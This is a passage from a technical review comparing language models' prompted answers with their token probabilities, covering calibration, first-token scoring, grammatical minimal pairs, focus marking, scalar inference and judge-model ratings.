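Models' written confidence was less accurate than their token probabilities in these tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state, as a percentage, how confident they were in each answer option. The average error of these percentages was 0.39 in the base models and 0.61 in the tuned ones, compared with 0.06 and 0.22 for the probabilities of the answer letters. The test is harsh because it covers wrong options as well as the model's own choice. Still, the tuned models that can describe a distribution of outcomes do much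 worse at stating how likely an answer is to be right.

A model's judgment of an answer also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models whether a given answer was correct and read the probability of "true". That probability was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's own turn than when the same answer was in the user's turn. Putting the answer in the user's turn gives a better calibrated judgment.

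### The first token and the written answer

Reading a letter's probability as the model's answer assumes that the reply begins with that letter. Base models usually comply, because a prompt that ends with "Answer:" leaves little else to write. Tuned models often begin with a phrase. The probability that a tuned model chooses C is the sum over all replies that choose C,

$$P(\text{C} \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ chooses C}} P(y \mid x)$$

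and the probability of "C" as the first token covers only the replies that start with it.

Suppose a model starts its reply with "The" or "I" 95% of the time, with "A" 4% of the time, and with "C" 1% of the time. A tester who compares only the probabilities of the letters concludes that the model prefers A by four to one. But if the model chooses C in 90% of the replies that start with "The" or "I", it chooses C about 86% of the time overall.

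*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives two examples of how scoring the first token can go wrong. The reply "I believe the answer is A" starts with a word that isn't an option, and "A possible answer could be C" starts with the article "A", which can be mistaken for option A. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores badly misrepresent what tuned models write, and that the scores are more sensitive than the written answers to the prompt's format and the position of the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the mismatch persists even when the prompt tells the model to start with the option's letter.

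Models that reason before they answer are an extreme case. In Ansari's number test, the small Qwen3-0.6B assigned a probability of 0.99965 to starting its reply with the marker that opens a block of reasoning. All the numbers together had a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-15}$ at that position. Rescaling the number probabilities to add up to 1 would describe only replies that start with a number, which the model almost never produces.

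Prefilling the reply avoids some but not all of these problems. Even after "Answer: ", the tuned Mistral-7B almost never wrote a bare number and stopped. Ansari therefore reports the total probability of all valid answers alongside their relative probabilities and excludes models whose total is below 10%. Any tester with access to token probabilities can make this check.

The spelling of the answer also matters, because "D" and "D" with a space in front are usually separate tokens, as with "Yes" in the grammar prompts. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared them on MMLU by putting the space either at the end of the prompt or in the answer token. In all 15 models, the answer token with the space gave higher accuracy, although the difference was not statistically significant in two of them. The gain on MMLU ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, but Qwen2.5-72B gained more than 11 points on HellaSwag, a test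 that asks for the likeliest continuation of a short text. The choice also changed which model came first on MMLU:

| Model | Letter alone | Letter with space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

Measured calibration also depends on whether the letter is read alone or with the space. Base Gemma 3 4B had a calibration error of 7.4 points with the letter alone and 1.7 with the space. The tuned version had an error of about 20 points either way, so tuning worsened calibration with either token. The increase was 13 points with the letter alone and nearly 19 with the space, the token that suits the base model.

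## Models from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters: better answers, little agreement

Accuracy and calibration scores don't measure whether a model's answers still follow the preferences in its probabilities. That requires comparing the two methods pair by pair, which Song and colleagues did with 21 open models, from a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to a Llama 3.1 with 405 billion.

### Two difference scores

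The test has 1,048 minimal pairs. Song and colleagues took 670 from *BLiMP*, ten for each type of contrast. The other 378 come from collections of example sentences in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, limited to pairs that differ in a single word. The direct score for a pair is the difference between the two log probabilities:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(\text{good}) - \log P(\text{bad})$$

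The prompted score for a forced choice averages over both orders. With $q_1$ again the prompt that puts the good sentence first and $q_2$ the prompt that puts it second,

$$\Delta_{\text{prompted}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log \frac{P(\text{"1"} \mid q_1)}{P(\text{"2"} \mid q_1)} + \log \frac{P(\text{"2"} \mid q_2)}{P(\text{"1"} \mid q_2)}\Big]$$

A positive score means the model prefers the good sentence, and a larger positive score means a stronger preference. As in Pasternak's rule, a constant preference for one number cancels out.

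Song and colleagues wrote eight prompts. Five show both sentences and ask which is better, more grammatical or more acceptable, or which one the model would be more likely to produce. The other three show one sentence at a time, and the score is the difference between the model's margins on the two sentences. Every prompt ends with "My answer is" so that a number is the natural next token. Tuned models received the prompts in their own chat format.

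### Where prompting overtakes probabilities

Every model scored above chance with both methods. In models below 70 billion parameters, probabilities were more accurate. From 70 billion up, prompting was. The regression behind this result has the same form as Hu and Frank's, and the interaction between size and method was 0.22 (p < .0001). With *S* as the size in billions of parameters and *M* equal to 1 for prompting and 0 for probabilities, the fitted equation is

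$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.644 + 0.031 \ln S - 0.576\,M + 0.221\,M \ln S$$

It implies the following accuracies.

| Size | Probabilities | Prompted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 84.0% | 76.3% | +7.7 |
| 7 billion | 84.6% | 82.6% | +2.0 |
| 32 billion | 85.2% | 87.4% | −2.2 |
| 70 billion | 85.5% | 89.4% | −4.0 |
| 405 billion | 86.1% | 92.9% | −6.8 |

As the models grow 270-fold, probability-based accuracy rises by about two points and prompted accuracy by almost 17. The two lines meet at about 14 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion where the group of large models begins. These figures differ because the study has very few models in between. Apart from Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, every model in the smaller group has 13 billion or fewer, where the equation puts probabilities ahead or level. The results therefore place the crossover somewhere between about 13 and 70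 billion.

The p-value also overstates the certainty, because the regression treats the answers as independent although they all come from the same 21 models and 1,048 pairs. The direction of the effect is easier to trust, and it is consistent with the shrinking gap that Hu and Frank saw in base models.

The model size at which prompting overtakes token probabilities probably varies. When Bondielli and colleagues split their multiple-choice results by question set, prompting needed larger models to overtake probabilities on SciQ, a set of science questions, than on OpenBookQA. Probabilities did unusually well on SciQ, at 65% to 85%, so prompting needed a higher score to overtake them.

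### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate methods must agree on most pairs, simply because both are usually right. Suppose each gets 90% of pairs right and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from unrelated answers, then

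$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when the methods agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Song and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.25 across models and prompts. Two methods that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.25 means they agree 86.5% of the time, a quarter of the way from 82% to 100%.

This calculation holds only if the chance level is 82%, which depends on how the researchers code the answers. In their data the grammatical sentence is always the first member of the pair, and the swapped prompts serve only to cancel position preferences. Choosing the first member is therefore the same as being right, and the chance level is 82%. If they had labelled the members at random, each method would choose the first one about half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86.5% agreement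 would give a kappa of 0.73.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the fitted accuracies are 85.5% for token probabilities and 89.4% for prompting. At these accuracies, a kappa of 0.25 means the two methods agree on 83.5% of pairs. Only the prompt is right on 10.2% of pairs and only the probabilities on 6.3%, so the methods disagree on 16.5% of pairs although their accuracies differ by only about four points. The disagreement rate for the tuned Gemma-3-4B on Ukrainian is similar, at 17.3%.

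Low agreement between the methods helps testers find errors. In the example with two 90% accurate methods, both are wrong on about 4% of the pairs where they agree, while either method alone is wrong on 10% of all pairs. They disagree on the other 13.5% of pairs, where one of them must be wrong, so a tester knows which pairs to recheck. If the methods shared all their errors, comparing them would not help find any.

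Kappa ignores how strong each preference is, so Song and colleagues also correlated the two scores across pairs. They dropped every pair on which more than 95% of the models gave the same answer. For the remaining 294 pairs, the correlation between a model's prompted scores and its own direct scores never exceeded 0.25, so one score accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in the other.

Two features of the design lower this figure. First, dropping the easy pairs removes much of the variation that both methods can detect. Within the OLMo-2 models, the average correlation was about 0.13 on the 294 pairs but 0.36 on all 1,048. Second, the grammatical sentence always comes first, so both scores are usually positive, and a correlation ignores this shared positive average. Two unrelated methods with 90% accuracy would correlate at zero under this coding. Randomizing the order within each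 pair would raise their correlation to about 0.62, assuming normally distributed scores.

Agreement rises slowly with size. Song and colleagues fitted a trend across all combinations of one model's prompted scores with another's direct scores. When both sets of scores come from models of the same size, the trend gives a correlation between them of 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.20 at 405 billion on the disputed pairs. On all pairs, the correlations are 0.33 and 0.46.

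Highly accurate models can also differ from people in where they make the most errors. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, prompted five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 1,184 sentence pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry*. Most scored above the human figure of about 93%, though a rule that discards answers such as "equally acceptable" raised their scores a little. The models did worst on binding, the rules that govern words like "herself", while people did worst on ellipsis.

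### Why accuracy can converge without agreement

If a model answered by consulting its own probabilities, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict another model's. Any two good models have similar probabilities, so Song and colleagues made the comparison fair by using versions of OLMo-2 that learned from the same data in a different order. A model's prompted scores predicted its own direct scores no better than they predicted the other version's. The difference in correlation was −0.01 on the disputed pairs and less than 0.001 on all pairs, and neither was significant. As Pasternak notes, this null result cannot prove that the models lack access to their own probabilities. It does show how both methods could become accurate without agreeing much beyond chance, since each can get a sentence right by reflecting English grammar without drawing on the other. If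 both methods went from 90% to 95% accuracy with unrelated errors, they would agree on 90.5% of pairs instead of 82%, and kappa would stay at zero.

In a second experiment, models chose between two final words for 1,000 items in each of four sets: sentences from Wikipedia, recent news sentences, nonsense sentences built on the grammar of the news ones, and random strings of words. Neither word is correct for the nonsense sentences and random strings, so prompted judgments and token probabilities cannot agree there by both being right. Within the OLMo-2 models, the correlation between the two methods was 0.36 to 0.40 on Wikipedia and news but only 0.16 to 0.19 on the other two sets. Much of the agreement on real text therefore seems to come from both methods finding the right answer. On random strings, the fitted correlation still rises with model size, from 0.08 at 1.5 billion parameters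 to 0.28 at 405 billion. The answers of large models therefore do reflect something about which strings are likely, but they reflect other models' probabilities as closely as the model's own.

When prompted, large models answer correctly on many pairs that they get wrong when scored by their probabilities. This suggests that prompts test a partly separate ability, which accuracy alone could not show. If prompts merely hid the knowledge in the probabilities, a model that had overcome this handicap should give the same answers under both methods, including the wrong ones. Pasternak suggests that the methods differ because a prompt tests what a model does with a sentence in its input, while a probability tests whether the model would produce that sentence. Pasternak loosely compares this to comprehension and production in people.

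A control by Bondielli and colleagues with 51 models fits this reading. They scored each answer option by its probability after the question and the full list of options, instead of turning it into a free-standing statement. These scores rose with model size about as steeply as prompted accuracy did, and the slopes did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). The gap between the two methods seems to depend on whether the tested text is part of a question, not on whether the tester reads the model's answer or its probabilities.

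Noise could explain part of the low agreement, because each prompt wording adds its own error, which pulls the correlation toward zero. The direct scores were stable, since those of the OLMo-2 twins matched closely. Song and colleagues do not report how well the eight prompts agree with one another, so the true correlation between answers and probabilities may be higher than 0.25.

### Ratings of varied sentences

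Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, seem to have found the opposite, since their abstract calls models' ratings and normalised log probabilities "highly correlated". They used an old machine-translation system to translate 75 sentences from news, books and Wikipedia into Czech, French or German and back, which produced 225 damaged versions. One begins "A piece in a corner, spliced were put forward". People rated all 300 sentences for naturalness from 1 to 4, after seeing a relevant image, an irrelevant image or no image. Seven models that accept images did the same, and the researchers also computed log probabilities for the five open ones.

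Ranking such different sentences by total log probability would mostly rank them by length. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, who also worked on the image study, explains that researchers therefore filter out length and word frequency. One formula, the syntactic log-odds ratio, does both:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P(s) - \log P_u(s)}{n}$$

Here *n* is the sentence length, and $P_u(s)$ is the product of the individual word frequencies, which ignores word order. Jang and colleagues found that dividing by the number of tokens was enough. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

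| Model | Ratings and probabilities, no image | Ratings and probabilities, irrelevant image | Ratings and people, no image | Probabilities and people, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| InternVL3-1B | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

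"Highly correlated" describes only the top two models. Across all image conditions, the correlation was 0.70 for those two and between 0.28 and 0.52 for the rest. The lower correlations come mainly from poor ratings. InternVL3-1B's probabilities matched people's ratings almost equally well with and without images, but the match between its own ratings and people's fell from 0.66 to 0.16 when an irrelevant image came first. In the top two models, ratings matched people's better than probabilities did. This study, too, found that probabilities work better in weak models and prompting works better in stronger ones, but it tested only five models.

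Even 0.70 is far above anything in the grammar study, mainly because the sentences differ so much in quality. People gave the originals 3.54 on average and the damaged versions 1.96, and any reasonable method will notice a difference that large. Suppose that each method measures the same underlying quality with its own independent error. If quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ and each error one of $\sigma_e$, the correlation between the methods is

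$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With $\sigma_e = 1$ and a wide range of quality, $\sigma_q = 1.5$, the correlation is 0.69. If the items are nearly alike, with $\sigma_q = 0.5$, it falls to 0.20, even though both methods are as precise as before. Disputed minimal pairs are nearly alike in this way. Compressed scores also lower the correlation. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and token probabilities correlated at 0.26 in base models and at about zero in tuned ones, whose scores bunched near the top of both scales.

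Two methods can also disagree often on single decisions even when their scores correlate strongly. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.70 means that the two methods order two randomly chosen sentences the same way about 75% of the time. Two methods with 90% accuracy and a kappa of only 0.25 agree on 86.5% of pairs. The link between the methods is thus stronger in the image study, although they give the same verdict more often in the grammar study. In a capable model, either method should give a similar rough ranking of many texts, but the two may disagree about which of two nearly equal texts is better.

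Probabilities do not always perform well on varied sentences. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from several collections, in which most bad sentences contain a single error. They measured how often a randomly chosen good sentence scores above a randomly chosen bad one. The figure never exceeded 75%, even with length and word frequency filtered out, although the same models got about 80% of the matched pairs right. They argue that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message as well as on its grammar. The two sentences in a matched pair have nearly the same message. In a pool, differences between messages can outweigh one grammatical error, but they are less likely to outweigh the more extensive damage done by a bad translation.

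### Size, release date and tuning

Song and colleagues attribute the better answers to "larger, newer models", but their design cannot separate the effects of size, release date and tuning. All their OLMo-2 models are base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and Mistral Large with 123 billion appear only in tuned form. The regression has no term for tuning, so its coefficient of 0.22 for size includes some of the effect of tuning. All the models came out in the second half of 2024, so release date matters less within the study than in comparisons with earlier studies, whose models also had older training data and tuning methods.

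Other studies separate some of these factors. In White and Arase's study, yes/no scores rose with size among base models alone. In Bondielli and colleagues' multiple-choice results, prompted accuracy rose about as steeply in base models as in tuned ones. Tuning therefore cannot explain the whole trend. Pasternak later found a much wider reversal on focus marking, but that result comes only from tuned models, so it cannot help separate size from tuning.

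Agreement is harder to determine than accuracy. The twins exist only at 7 and 13 billion parameters, below the sizes at which prompting clearly does better. For the largest models, the closest available match is the base or tuned version of the same model, and repeating the analysis on those models again found no sign that they predict themselves best. Bondielli and colleagues tested base and tuned versions across a wide range of sizes, a sample well suited to testing whether tuning raises or lowers agreement, but they left analysis of the questions on which the two methods disagree for later work.

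## Tests where prompting wins clearly: focus marking and scalar inference

In the grammar tests behind the 2025 crossover, prompting led by only a few points, even in the largest models. Two studies from 2026 found larger leads for prompting on sentences whose acceptability depends on context. Pasternak tested emphasis, and Cho's *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested what models infer from a weak word such as "some".

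### Emphasis that depends on context

English speakers use stress to mark the part of a sentence that is new or contrasted, which linguists call the focus. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Both sentences are fine without the question. Focus can also determine whether a sentence is true. If Mary gave her teacher one book, her friend another and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

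Pasternak wrote 282 minimal pairs of six kinds by hand.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Context, shortened | Sentence | Right emphasis | Wrong emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" | 52 | The pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. | Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the bar. | BAR | DRINKS |
| Answer to a question | 50 | The question is who Phil gave a book to. | Phil gave a book to the senator. | SENATOR | BOOK |
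| "Too" | 50 | The senior engineer got a bonus, | and the junior engineer got a bonus, too. | JUNIOR | BONUS |
| "Usually", "mostly" | 40 | Dolly pays cash for most of her rugs. | Dolly mostly uses cash to buy rugs. | CASH | RUGS |
| Correction | 40 | Sarah bought a red shirt, not a green one. | Sarah didn't buy the green shirt. | GREEN | SHIRT |
| Contrast after a negation | 50 | Sandy didn't unlock the door. | The door is still locked. | LOCKED | DOOR |

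Pasternak marked the focus in eight ways: capital letters, HTML underlining, and bold, italic and emphasised text in both HTML and Markdown. That makes 2,256 pairs. The 17 models, all tuned, come from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and have 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

For the probability score, the context *C* usually went into the user's message and the test sentence into the model's reply. A pair counts as correct if the good sentence is more probable given *C*. Unlike the bare sentences in the grammar tests, each test sentence is part of a reply, the kind of text that tuning directly trains the model to produce. The forced-choice and yes/no prompts also included the context, and Pasternak wrote two versions of each.

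Some placements of stress are more natural than others regardless of context. In "Mary greeted the vicar", a reader is more likely to stress "vicar" than "the", so a model could get such a pair right without using the context. To test for this, Pasternak also ran every item without its context. Larger models still scored slightly but significantly above chance, so the pairs are somewhat biased. Scores were much higher with the context, which means the models did use it.

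### Forced choice takes the lead in some larger models

The probability score beat chance in all 17 models, and in the smaller ones it also beat both kinds of prompt. Prompted accuracy generally rose with size, and forced choice usually did better than yes/no questions, especially in larger models.

Forced choice was significantly better than the probability score in five of 34 comparisons, which covered 17 models with two forced-choice prompts each. Four of the five were in Gemma 4, all by a wide margin. They came from one prompt each for the 12- and 26-billion-parameter models and both prompts for the 31-billion-parameter model. The fifth was one prompt for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, with a smaller margin.

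Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% and 91.7% with its two forced-choice prompts, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%. These are the three highest scores of any model and method. In Gemma 4 31B, forced choice did better than probabilities on all six kinds of pair. In Qwen3.5 27B, it did better on only some kinds, partly because the probability score was already nearly perfect on several.

No Qwen3 model showed this lead, not even the one with 32 billion parameters, so size alone does not produce it. Total parameter count can also be misleading, because mixture-of-experts models such as Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Both did worse than smaller ordinary models in their families, especially when prompted.

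### A stylistic penalty on probabilities

Pasternak proposes that tuned models rarely emphasise words unless asked, so any reply with bold tags or capitals is unlikely, which would distort a comparison of probabilities. In a forced choice, the marked sentences are in the prompt, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the model is to write them. The model also sees both sentences together, which makes it clear that they differ only in emphasis.

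A general reluctance to emphasise words cannot be the whole explanation, because both sentences in a pair carry the same mark. Let $m_w$ be the probability that the model opens a bold tag just before word *w*. If tags are rare, leaving one out costs almost nothing, and the comparison comes down roughly to

$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \approx \frac{m_{\text{senator}}}{m_{\text{book}}}$$

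Suppose the question makes a tag before "senator" five times as likely as one before "book". If tuning divides both probabilities by 100, the ratio is still five and the model still gets the pair right. But if tuning divides the first by 100 and the second by only 10, the ratio falls to one half and the model gets the pair wrong. So the penalty can lower accuracy only if it is uneven. Differences in reward or imprecise estimates could make it uneven, since training does little to make a model accurate about text that it almost never sees or writes.

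A correction from an earlier line of work could remove part of such a penalty. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, dealt with multiple-choice answers that lose probability to other wordings of the same idea, as "computer" does to "PC". They reweight each answer by how likely it was before the question. For focus, the matching score would be

$$\log P(s \mid C) - \log P(s \mid C_0)$$

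where $C_0$ is the same conversation without the background. Suppose that with the question, the sentence with "SENATOR" has a log probability of −31 and the one with "BOOK" has −30, so the plain comparison picks "BOOK". If the scores without the question are −35 and −31, the question raised the first sentence by 4 and the second by only 1, and the corrected score picks "SENATOR". Pasternak's control runs provide the scores without the context, so this correction would be easy to test.

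The wide margin on focus for the tuned 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 may come partly from its probabilities being poor in general. The model also had a poor plain score in White and Arase's grammar tests, which contain no emphasis marks.

### Random symbols as emphasis marks

If unusual style hurts probability-based judgments more than prompted ones, even stranger marks should widen the gap. In a second experiment, Pasternak replaced the standard marks with ten random ones. Each is a string of three to five symbols placed before the stressed word and mirrored after it, as in "Lucy only \$:#swam#:\$ yesterday". This makes 2,820 pairs.

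Accuracy generally fell, but the probability score still beat chance in every model. Since the training data presumably never used these marks for emphasis, the models must have learned something about focus beyond bold and italics.

In nearly every model, forced choice lost fewer points than the probability score did when random marks replaced the standard ones. Forced choice won significantly in 12 of the 34 comparisons, up from 5. In small models, its smaller loss could simply mean that probabilities started higher and had further to fall. Pasternak checked for this with a regression that predicts accuracy on the random marks from accuracy on the standard ones. For the same starting accuracy, forced choice kept significantly more of it. Forced choice also lost less in four of the five cases where it had started ahead.

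Pasternak predicted this result, which supports the explanation but does not confirm it, because random symbols change more than style. They are unlikely as output and also unfamiliar as signs of emphasis. A forced-choice prompt helps with the unfamiliarity, since it shows the same symbols around one word in sentence A and around another in sentence B.

The yes/no results suggest that seeing both sentences helps. A yes/no prompt also puts the marked sentence in the input, so if that were enough to avoid the penalty, yes/no accuracy should have held up too. Instead it stayed around chance with the random marks, and in the regression it kept less of its starting accuracy than the probability score did. Pasternak accepts that seeing both sentences may be the more important advantage, but adds that the yes/no prompts may just have been poor.

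A more direct test would tell the model, in the user's message, to put the key word in bold. The probability score should then recover, because the marks would be requested. Testing base models would help too. If their probabilities did just as badly, the cause would be that such marks are rare in ordinary text, and if they did better, the cause would be tuning. Pasternak tested only tuned models and only one kind of linguistic contrast, and suggests extending the comparison to nonsense sentences, non-standard dialects, offensive language and false statements.

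Prompting does not always work well for emphasis. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked models to label each word in sentences from audiobooks as not prominent, prominent or very prominent. The correct labels came from the recordings.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted (200 sentences) | 58.8% |
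| Qwen3.8 27B, prompted, no examples | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, prompted, 500 examples | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, linear probe of internal states | 66.7% |
| Best model that hears the recording | 84.7% |

This task is harder than Pasternak's because the model has to label every word instead of choosing between two versions, and because the text often doesn't determine which words are emphasized. Two people reading the same text aloud agreed on only 63.8% of the labels. The study did not compare sentence probabilities, so it does not show which method would have done better. But the probe found information about emphasis that the answers did not reflect, even in a model with 27 billion parameters.

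### Scalar inference

"Some cookies were eaten" would be true even if all of them were eaten, but listeners usually conclude that not all were, because the speaker could have said "all". Linguists call this conclusion a scalar inference because "some" and "all" are a weaker and a stronger term on the same scale. Similarly, "The movie is good" can suggest that the movie is not excellent.

Cho tested 60 such word pairs in 100 sentences each on two families of tuned models, Flan-T5 in three sizes and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The probability score compares "The movie is not excellent", which expresses the inference, with "The movie is excellent" as continuations of "The movie is good". Cho also used three differently worded prompts to ask whether the inference follows, showing the candidates either one at a time or together. Cho always counts the inference as the right answer.

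Prompted scores were higher than probability scores in nearly all conditions. The few exceptions were smaller Flan-T5 models judging one candidate at a time. Qwen2's probability scores were very low, while its prompted scores were often nearly perfect. None of the models has more than 7 billion parameters, so they are all smaller than the size at which prompting overtakes probabilities on grammar, and prompting's lead here cannot be due to reaching that size.

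The prompts elicit judgments about what follows from a sentence, while the probability score seems to measure what a writer would put next. A writer who has just called a movie good may well go on to call it excellent, and has little reason to add that it is not excellent if readers will infer that anyway.

The sentence with "not" also starts at a disadvantage because it is longer. For it to win,

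$$P(\text{not}) \times P(\text{excellent} \mid \text{not}) > P(\text{excellent})$$

where each probability is for the next word after "The movie is good. The movie is". Suppose "not" has a probability of 5%, "excellent" after "not" has 2%, and "excellent" directly after "is" has 1%. The left side is 0.1%, so the sentence with "not" is ten times less likely, whatever the model would conclude about the movie.

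The comparison is also unreliable because a string's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, as Hu and colleagues argue. In their example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. Cho's two candidates are both grammatical but have opposite messages, so their probabilities may differ for the same reason.

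A better-designed probability score does help predict the inference. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, measured how strongly a language model expects the stronger word in a frame such as "This student is intelligent, but not brilliant". Listeners should rule out "brilliant" more readily when they expect it as an alternative. Across word pairs, the model's expectation for the exact word did not robustly predict how often people draw the inference, but its average expectation over words with similar meanings did.

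The same article reports that people draw the inference far more often for some word pairs than for others, from 4% for "ugly" and "hideous" to 100% for "sometimes" and "always". A model that always draws the inference would therefore score 100% in Cho's test without matching how people respond.

Cho measured how much the share of inferences changed from one word pair to the next. When Qwen2 models were given both candidates, seven of the nine combinations of model and prompt had a slope of exactly zero, so the model gave the same answer for every word pair. Cho's prompts always list the inference as option 1, so a model that always answers "1" gets a perfect score. The nearly perfect Qwen2 results may therefore reflect a preference for "1". Prompting also did better in Qwen2 when each prompt showed a single candidate, which avoids this problem because the test compares the probability of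 "Yes" for the two candidates.

Across items, the prompted and probability-based preferences correlated at between −0.15 and 0.27. A weak correlation is unsurprising because the two kinds of score are so different. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024), an earlier comparison on a similar task, found that predictions changed with the scoring method, both within one model and between models.

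### Production and comprehension

Pasternak argues that interpreting input is as much a part of a language model's task as generating output, and that the two need not draw on the same knowledge. If prompts test comprehension and probabilities test production, as Pasternak suggests, both are needed. Pasternak is objecting to the view that only probabilities reflect real competence and that prompted answers about grammar are just learned facts about language. One could hold that view if models answer such questions without drawing on their own probabilities, as Song and colleagues concluded.

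There is good evidence that language models can be better at judging text than producing it, or the reverse. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 tuned models as both writers and judges on the same items. In one test, the models either filled a gap with a word such as "the" or "a", or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Many models judged better than they wrote. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters scored 56 points higher as a judge. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote perfectly but scored 14 and 18 points lower as judges. Most models were also no more likely to write the right word on items they had judged correctly than on items they had misjudged.

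However, these results do not fit Pasternak's mapping well. On focus and grammar, small models do better by probability, which under that mapping would mean they are better at production. In Sieker and Zarrieß's study, smaller models were usually better at comprehension. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. But Sieker and Zarrieß tested both roles with prompts, so both required the model to follow an explicit instruction, while in the focus and grammar tests only the prompts did. The extra demand of an explicit question could therefore explain the small models' gap between probability and prompting without any difference between production and comprehension.

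Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, that the probability of a token given its context does not separate production from interpretation. After "John infuriated Bill", the probability of "He" does not show whether "He" means John or Bill. People who read "He" choose the subject, John, more often than people who are free to mention either man next. Lam and colleagues therefore had to use prompts to test both tasks. The largest Llama model they tested came close to the human difference with one yes/no prompt, while Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters did not show it with any of four prompts.

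In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 topics, then recomputed the probability of each token after a request to write the poem and after a request to rate it. Switching from the writing request to the rating request changed the token probabilities about 1.8 times as much as rewording the writing request did, and four other models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that framing alone creates something like a production–perception distinction.

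The difference is small, though. The probabilities under the two framings correlated at 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.99 or higher for most pairs of writing requests, and the effect of the framing faded as the poem went on. This doesn't settle the question for minimal pairs, because a high correlation over all the tokens of a poem mostly reflects that some words are easier to predict than others. The framing could still change which of two sentences that differ only in emphasis is more probable.

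Probes like the one Li and Kim used complicate the division further, because they need only a model's internal states after it reads a sentence. A probe is arguably a more direct test of comprehension than a prompt, which also requires the model to report the result. In the audiobook study, the probe did better than the prompts for the same model.

Comparing probabilities is also an odd test of production. Hu and colleagues note a tension in their results: models almost always write grammatical text, yet the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap heavily. One reason may be that a comparison often involves two strings the model would hardly ever write. This is true of the focus pairs, since a tuned model would normally answer "Phil gave a book to the senator" without marking focus. To test production, one could ask the model to answer the question with the stressed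 word in capitals and see which word it capitalizes.

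## Commercial judge models: stated confidence against token probabilities

A judge model's task is less clear-cut than a minimal pair, which has a right answer and only requires the tester to know which sentence the model prefers. A judge might read a news article and another model's summary of it, then grade how well the summary covers the article. People who run judges at scale want a graded score as well as a verdict, so that they can rank outputs or send doubtful cases to a person. They can compute that score from the probabilities of the judge's answer tokens after prompting it for a verdict, or they can prompt the judge to state its confidence.

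### An expected rating

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave GPT models a task description and a quality to grade, such as coherence. The model wrote its own list of evaluation steps and then rated each text, usually from 1 to 5. One rating tended to dominate, and the models wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. To break the ties, Liu and colleagues weighted each possible rating by its probability:

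$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot P(i)$$

Suppose a judge gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 60%, 20% and 5% for one summary, and 2%, 8%, 50%, 30% and 10% for a second. The most likely rating is 3 for both, but the expected ratings are 3.10 and 3.38, so the second summary ranks higher by expected rating.

Sharpening reduces what this method can recover. Cubing each probability and rescaling, as in the earlier example with "1" and "2", brings the expected ratings to 3.03 and 3.19. A judge that put nearly all its probability on 3 would score both summaries at 3.00.

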